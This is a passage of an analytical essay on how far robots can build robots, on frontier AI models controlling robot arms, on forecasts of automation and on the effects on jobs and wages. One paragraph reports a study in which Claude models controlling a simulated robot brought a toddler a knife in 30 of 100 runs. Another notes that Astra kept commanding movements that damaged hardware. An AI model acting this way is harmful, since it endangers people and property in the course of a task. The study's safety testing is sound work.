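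| Batteries | Coat electrodes and assemble cells | Maintain the lines and deal with faults |
| Finished robot | Move parts and drive many of the screws | Connect wires, do precise assembly, find faults |

The table gives a general picture, since factories differ and nobody appears to have published a count of the human hours that go into one robot. But people still do mainly the work that is irregular or involves flexible parts, which is also the work robots do worst.

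Making each robot part also takes machines and buildings. A bearing factory, for example, needs a building and grinding machines, which themselves contain bearings. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* puts robot manufacturing at only 1.4% of output in its fastest-growing economy, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. To build robots without people, robots would have to take over the work on building sites and in machine shops too. Even if they made everything except the chips, their numbers could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

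### What robots do in robot factories

Robots have helped build robots for years without general-purpose AI. A representative of the Japanese manufacturer FANUC told Knuhtsen and colleagues about a "dark factory", which can run without lights, where robots build a new robot every 80 seconds. The factory probably doesn't average that pace all year, because it would then make about 394,000 robots, roughly two-thirds of all the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. The robots are entirely pre-programmed, and they schedule downtime for a person to come in and make repairs.

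UBTech describes the humanoid robot factory it opened in Liuzhou, China, in September 2026 as "robots building robots". Its wheeled Cruzr robots stack and unstack pallets, load parts and carry materials, as 曹 (2026) reports in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*. Lifting aids and robot arms designed to work beside people handle final assembly. People still do some of the precise work, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*.

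Each UBTech humanoid contains more than 2,000 fasteners of about 50 types, which automated stations tighten, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). If a humanoid tightened each fastener with a 99.9% chance of success and no retries, it would get every fastener right in only about one robot out of seven. Special-purpose stations are therefore a sensible choice, but they mean that UBTech's humanoids are not reproducing themselves.

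The factory is designed to make 10,000 robots a year, or one every ten minutes, but when it opened, UBTech had tested that pace only in simulation and during start-up. In April, 11 UBTech humanoids were still practicing moving bins and sorting parts at a car plant elsewhere in Liuzhou, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi*. Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports that at a robot training center in the city, an experienced trainer gets about one usable movement from 50 attempts and a novice one from 300.

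Leju's automated line in Foshan can complete a humanoid robot every 30 minutes, compared with two hours on its pilot line in Shenzhen, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The industry blog Xpert.Digital reports that people at the Foshan plant still adjust workstations, wire sensitive electronics and clamp finished robots into test equipment.

Alex Gajewski of Pantograph predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind, Hindustan Times reports. He expects the planning software to be ready in time, so the uncertainty is how reliably robots can handle the parts. In Physical Intelligence's tests, a robot drove a single small screw correctly in 65% of attempts after practice. A demonstration with a few large, ready-made modules seems possible within two years. Assembling robots from thousands of parts at a useful pace would be much harder, and other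 factories would still have to supply the parts.

Samsung reportedly aims to automate its factories fully or nearly fully by 2030. According to Vedomosti's summary of a Bloomberg report, humanoid robots would work on the assembly lines and AI agents would supervise them. Samsung (2026) itself announced plans for "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 that would use AI agents and simulations of its production processes.

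Samsung's humanoids are at an early stage. The company's board watched a 90-minute demonstration on November 26, and the first public showing is due in January 2027, according to Kim (2026) in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*. Samsung plans only proof-of-concept trials in factories and logistics sites in 2027, 이 (2026) reports in *삼성·현대차·LG 휴머노이드 삼국지···공장 투입이 승부처*. That would leave three years to go from trials to a worldwide network of factories. Samsung could automate much more by then with conventional machines, so meeting the target would not prove that humanoids can run a factory.

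### Materials, energy and permits

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ore. Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* estimates that building an economy ten times today's size would lower that to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminum, which is far more abundant. Motors wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which matters little in a factory pump but more in a robot that has to carry its own motors. With such substitutes, a copper shortage would probably raise costs rather than stop growth. The supply of dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures, is harder to expand because it comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. A reader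 of *AI Industrial Takeoff — Part 1*, another posting of the calculation, objects that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's total output. Electronics makers would have to use much less of both metals long before costs rose that high.

Energy would slow growth more. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. With plants running around the clock, the calculation gives a doubling time of about 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 on nuclear power and 18 on solar power with batteries. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong points out that solar power also limits how quickly a factory can copy itself, because the panels must first collect enough energy to make the next factory and its panels. This is a good reason to doubt doubling times of days or weeks.

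Permits could delay construction further. Binder replies that if one place forbids automated factories, investors will build them in another. There is some support for this in China, where the components supplier Lingyi iTech went from planning a robot plant in Beijing to production in four months and credited the local government's help. But a copper mine has to be where the copper is, and a power line has to cross the land between a power plant and its customers. Binder himself expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first.

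Construction delays alone would not prevent rapid growth. If new buildings took two years to become useful, the doubling time in the calculation would rise from about 11 months to 17.

### Chip plants and skills that nobody has written down

Chip plants are harder to run without people than ordinary factories. They depend on specialized equipment, and a stoppage can cost $50 million a day, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That makes them a poor place for a robot to learn repairs by trial and error. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one kind of equipment improves more slowly than the others, it could hold them all back.

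Much of the skill is also tacit, meaning that experienced workers can't fully explain it. For example, a technician may recognize a failing pump by its sound. Binder's tables record the pumps and electricity that a chip plant buys, but not this knowledge. He assumes instead that his AI can do anything a human worker can. That assumption is reasonable for asking how fast such an economy could grow, but it doesn't establish when robots could start one.

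In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI could direct people's manual work while robots improve, so nobody would have to wait for a robot that can do every repair. If one task in 20 still needed people, and AI made those people six times as productive, the maximum increase in output would rise from 20-fold to 120-fold. The sixfold figure comes from their estimates for better workers and better-run firms. It excludes office workers who change jobs because the 20-fold figure already includes them.

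Meta's plan to have data center technicians follow an AI's instructions is an early version of this. Such instructions should work best where the hard part is knowing what to do, such as choosing which component to replace. They will help less with a seized bearing, where the technician has to feel how hard to pull. Workers would also have to accept constant monitoring, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge could take away some of their freedom.

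## How soon robots could take over much physical work

In 2025, teaching a robot a new task usually took hundreds of demonstrations. By August 2026, one was sometimes enough, and humanoid prices were falling by perhaps a quarter a year. Robots are also becoming dependable at some household tasks. Sunday Robotics says its ACT-2 model folded nine types of garment with 99.1% success, as Clark reports in *Import AI 466*. Its success rate was lower for blouses than for T-shirts, but still above 90%.

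At this rate, robots might be good enough for a lot of physical work within several years. Progress could speed up, because general-purpose AI models have begun to control robots.

### General AI models as robot controllers

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 17, 2026) argues that frontier models, the most capable general models, could overtake models specialized for robotics. Michael's full essay, *how frontier ai models could leapfrog*, explains that new frontier models have had little effect on robots because robot developers build on small language models. These are good enough to understand an instruction and recognize a cup, and a better language model doesn't improve the robot's movements.

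Michael thinks this could change abruptly once frontier models pass some threshold of ability. These models might control robots themselves, or help engineers build realistic simulations and extract movements from ordinary video. Forecasts based on how robot models improve with more robot data would then underestimate the pace of progress. But Michael also says that robots may simply need more real-world data, and that coding agents, though useful, had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics.

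OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three weeks later. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had tested general models on kitchen tasks by letting them choose every movement of a simulated arm. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. A specialized robot model scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. When the testing startup Robocurve asked models to put a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra also outperformed all 40 published robot models on the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark.

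Astra does well on tasks that require remembering earlier events, a weak point of many robot models. It succeeded in 92.1% of episodes on such tasks, compared with 60.8% for the best entry on the public leaderboard, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found that frontier models also recover well from failed movements.

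This skill seems to come mostly from general ability. *VIA* (2026) connected three OpenAI models of increasing strength to robots in the same way, and the models' success rates were 38%, 73% and 100%. Astra normally chooses where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the joint angles. When *Embo-Harness* (2026) had Astra command the joints directly, it succeeded only 20% of the time. Astra is apparently much better at interpreting the scene than at working out how a robot arm should move.

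Results on real hardware are less impressive. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine frontier models could control a real two-armed robot in six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a cap on a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt, with partial credit for completing some steps. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%. The models could usually identify the next step, but they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing the pen's cap so that it shot out of reach.

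The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. That trend can't continue for long, because a score of 48% can double only once more. Usefulness will then depend on how quickly the remaining failures disappear, which is a different and probably slower process. Astra graded every attempt from video, including its own, so the scores may be somewhat biased.

Speed and cost are bigger obstacles for now. The fastest setup, using Astra, completed about 54 steps an hour at $4.51 each, or roughly $245 an hour in model fees. The cheapest model cost $0.38 per step. A person who needs five seconds for a step, such as putting an object in a safe, would do 720 steps in an hour. The same number of steps would cost about $274 with even the cheapest model. But the lowest cost per step fell more than sixfold in under two months, and five more halvings would bring the $274 below $10.

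Walking is much further away. A Galbot team reports in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that a 30-second trial in simulation took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused during these calls, for nearly three hours in total, but a real robot would have fallen over while waiting for the first response.

Frontier models may therefore be more useful for producing training data. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) uses their successful attempts to train a small, fast model that runs beside the robot. The frontier models' long pauses matter little here, because engineers can cut them from the recordings. Most of VIA's successes cost a few dollars each. At $3 apiece, a few hundred recordings would cost about $1,000 and need no teleoperator. The method works only for tasks the frontier model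 can already do, and Astra closed a lid in only two of ten attempts.

Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, points out that a general model in the cloud can control any robot with an internet connection, so one software update could improve many kinds of machine at once. This could also speed up automation, but an update could spread the same fault to all of the machines. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models which nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios were much less safe when they controlled a simulated robot. One of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so real rates would be lower.

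These results support Michael's claim that general models can catch up suddenly, but they don't yet show that such models can do a day's work. Unsafe movements are a particular concern. The RoboDojo tests on real arms stopped after 33 attempts because Astra kept commanding movements that damaged the hardware.

### From demonstration to product

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in 2024 that a technology rarely reaches deployed robots within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration. Engineers need that time, he wrote in a passage quoted by Understanding AI, to learn how well a method works and to make failure unlikely when the robot is on its own.

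Google researchers trained the first vision-language-action model in 2023, so by this rule dependable products should arrive around 2033. The rule already looks too pessimistic for narrow jobs, since Dyna's robots were folding towels for paying customers by early 2026. But Brooks's rule is about robots that work by themselves, and the packing and laundry robots that run on Physical Intelligence's models still have remote staff to help when they get stuck.

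Self-driving cars are the usual example of such a delay. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license. The next year, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. As of September 2026, Waymo's robotaxis operated in 11 cities, and nobody could buy a fully self-driving car. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. If general-purpose robots followed exactly the same timeline, they would be working well in a limited number of places by 2037.

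The comparison with self-driving cars holds for rare events. If 10,000 robots each perform 1,000 actions a day, a one-in-a-million situation comes up ten times a day across the fleet. It also holds for the cost of expansion, because a company has to buy, house, repair and insure machines in every new place, however good the software is. Terms for robots' independence could also loosen. Brooks complains that this happened to "self-driving", which originally excluded any remote driver, the Los Angeles Times reports in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) calls the human intervention rate the key metric for self-driving cars, and it would work equally well for robots.

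The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker for jobs where mistakes do little harm. A robot that drops one towel in 100 can still be worth having, but a car that crashed on one trip in 100 would not be allowed on the road. A robot's owner can also start it on the easiest work, whereas a car has to handle everything on its route from its first trip. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* expects robots to do mainly low-value, low-intensity jobs at first.

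General-purpose robots, however, need a wider range of skills than self-driving cars. Driving is a single occupation with a few controls, and a system that works in one city already has most of what it needs to work in the next. A robot that learns to fold towels learns little that helps it with plumbing. The first useful robots should still arrive faster than self-driving cars did, but the spread from easy jobs to skilled trades could take longer.

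### How past forecasts have done

Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of predictions about when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, and most of those whose dates have passed were too optimistic. Skeptics have also been wrong. The yearly State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but investment roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Investors funded humanoids' potential long before customers had confirmed it.

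*The One Nine Thesis* (Rintamaki, 2026) made the boldest recent forecast, that robots could handle objects at human speed with at least 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. Rintamaki reasoned that developers could combine many sources of improvement, including simulation, video and more computing time per decision, some of which they had barely begun to scale.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 5, 2026 |
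|---|---|---|
| Wall Street analyst, 1983: the real market for personal robots is ten years away | 1993 | Wrong |
| South Korean minister, 2005: every Korean household will have a robot | 2020 | Wrong |
| Ford, 2016: mass production of a car without a steering wheel | 2021 | Wrong |
| Lyft's president, 2016: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Wrong |
| State of AI Report: humanoid investment will trail off | 2025 | Wrong |
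| Rintamaki, 2026: 90% general reliability at human speed | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Brooks, 2018: no robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 | 2028 | Holding so far |
| Gajewski, 2026: a robot that can assemble others of its kind | 2028 | Open |
| Chinese industry view, 2026: no humanoids doing wiring, welding or painting in car production for at least eight years | 2034 | Open |

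Rintamaki's forecast, which said only what "could" happen, has less than four weeks left. Some robots meet both conditions on a single job, such as turning packages barcode-side down. But in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar tasks, Figure's and Physical Intelligence's robots still fall short of 90%, and they usually work much more slowly than people.

The eight-year estimate reported by City News Service covers only humanoids. Fixed arms have welded and painted cars for decades, so humanoids may be slow to take over those jobs because they aren't needed there. Wiring is a more informative case, since people still do most of it. CATL's humanoids already plug flexible cables into battery packs, so humanoids could take over parts of the job well before 2034.

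Roboticists mostly doubt the largest claims. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that thousands of engineers at a recent conference in China watched a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. A vast majority voted no beforehand, and even more did afterward. This was not a proper survey, and engineers who voted no could still expect robots to do a quarter of all physical work by 2050.

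### How many robots it would take

Even perfect software would need bodies. The number of robots required is

robots needed = jobs replaced × 2,000 ÷ (H × s)

where 2,000 is the hours a person works in a year, H is the hours a robot works in a year and s is its speed relative to a person's. Suppose the world has a billion mainly physical jobs, a round number that is probably too low, and robots are to do a tenth of that work. If each robot lasts three years, manufacturers also have to replace a third of the fleet annually.

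| Hours a robot works per year | Speed relative to a person | Robots needed | Annual output to maintain the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 40 million | 13 million |
| 5,000 | 40% | 100 million | 33 million |
| 2,000 | 40% | 250 million | 83 million |

City News Service expects Chinese makers to ship 62,500 humanoids in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025. If they kept shipping that many each year and each robot lasted three years, the fleet would level off at about 190,000. In the middle case, those robots could do about 0.02% of the billion jobs, even if all of them did productive work. Making 33 million robots a year would take more than 3,000 factories like UBTech's new one, which is designed to make 10,000 a year.

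If output kept growing three-and-a-half-fold each year, it would reach 33 million robots a year in about 2031. If it doubled each year, it would reach that level in 2035, and if it grew by 50% a year, in about 2042. The fleet would reach its full size roughly a year later in each case. The world builds around 90 million motor vehicles a year, so building 33 million robots a year is feasible, but carmakers took decades to reach that scale and had customers for the cars all along.

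Fixed arms would speed up automation, since factories already install over 600,000 conventional robots a year and a general model could run many of them. Isola's software updates would help less than they seem to, because most existing industrial robots are already in use. If robots that build robots are developed, they could raise the growth rate later.

Robots therefore probably cannot take over a tenth of the world's physical work before the early 2030s, however much their software improves. Reaching that share by the mid-2030s would require robot production to double every year for nine years, and every robot would need a buyer. That pace is possible if robots become dependable soon, but much too fast if they take as long as self-driving cars.

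### What partial automation does to jobs and wages

Robots will be able to do some of the tasks in a plumber's or hotel laundry worker's job long before they can replace the worker. Estimates of job losses depend heavily on this distinction. According to Nautilus, a 2013 Oxford report estimated that machine learning and mobile robots put nearly half of all jobs at risk, while a later OECD figure was as low as 9%. The OECD analysis looked at the tasks within each job and found that most jobs included some that were hard to automate.

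If robots take over a share a of the work in an occupation, then

workers needed = original workers × (1 − a) × growth in demand

Suppose a laundry has 100 workers who spend 60% of their time folding. If robots do all the folding, 40 people can handle the rest. If lower prices bring in 30% more business, the laundry needs 52. It would keep all 100 only if business grew to 2.5 times its current level, which seems unlikely.

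The remaining workers could earn more or less than before. If they now mainly treat difficult stains, each hour of that skilled work supports two and a half times as much laundry, so the owner can afford to pay more for it. If they mainly push carts, wages will probably fall, because all 48 people who lost their jobs can do that work. Anyone who still folds by hand competes directly with the robot, and few employers would for long pay a folder much more than the robot costs for the same work. In the earlier example, that cost was $19.80 for an hour's worth of human work, or $6.20 with better software and fewer operators.

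Conventional robots have had different effects in different countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Many German workers stayed with their employer and took on new tasks, while most of the harm fell on young people entering the labor market. General-purpose robots might be harder to adjust to, because they could eventually do some of those service jobs too.

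Rivière and Denain describe the view that dexterous robots would be convenient for factories but not transformative. On this view, manufacturers have already divided their work between specialized machines and people who mostly think, so better robot hands would remove few bottlenecks. The counterargument is that smaller firms can't afford custom automation, and many still load machines by hand.

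Construction has more to gain from robots because the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers, and robots would fill those vacancies before displacing anyone. But building sites all differ and change daily, which makes them among the hardest places for robots to work. For the next several years, robots will probably compete mainly with people who load, sort, pack and fold, many of whom are poorly paid.
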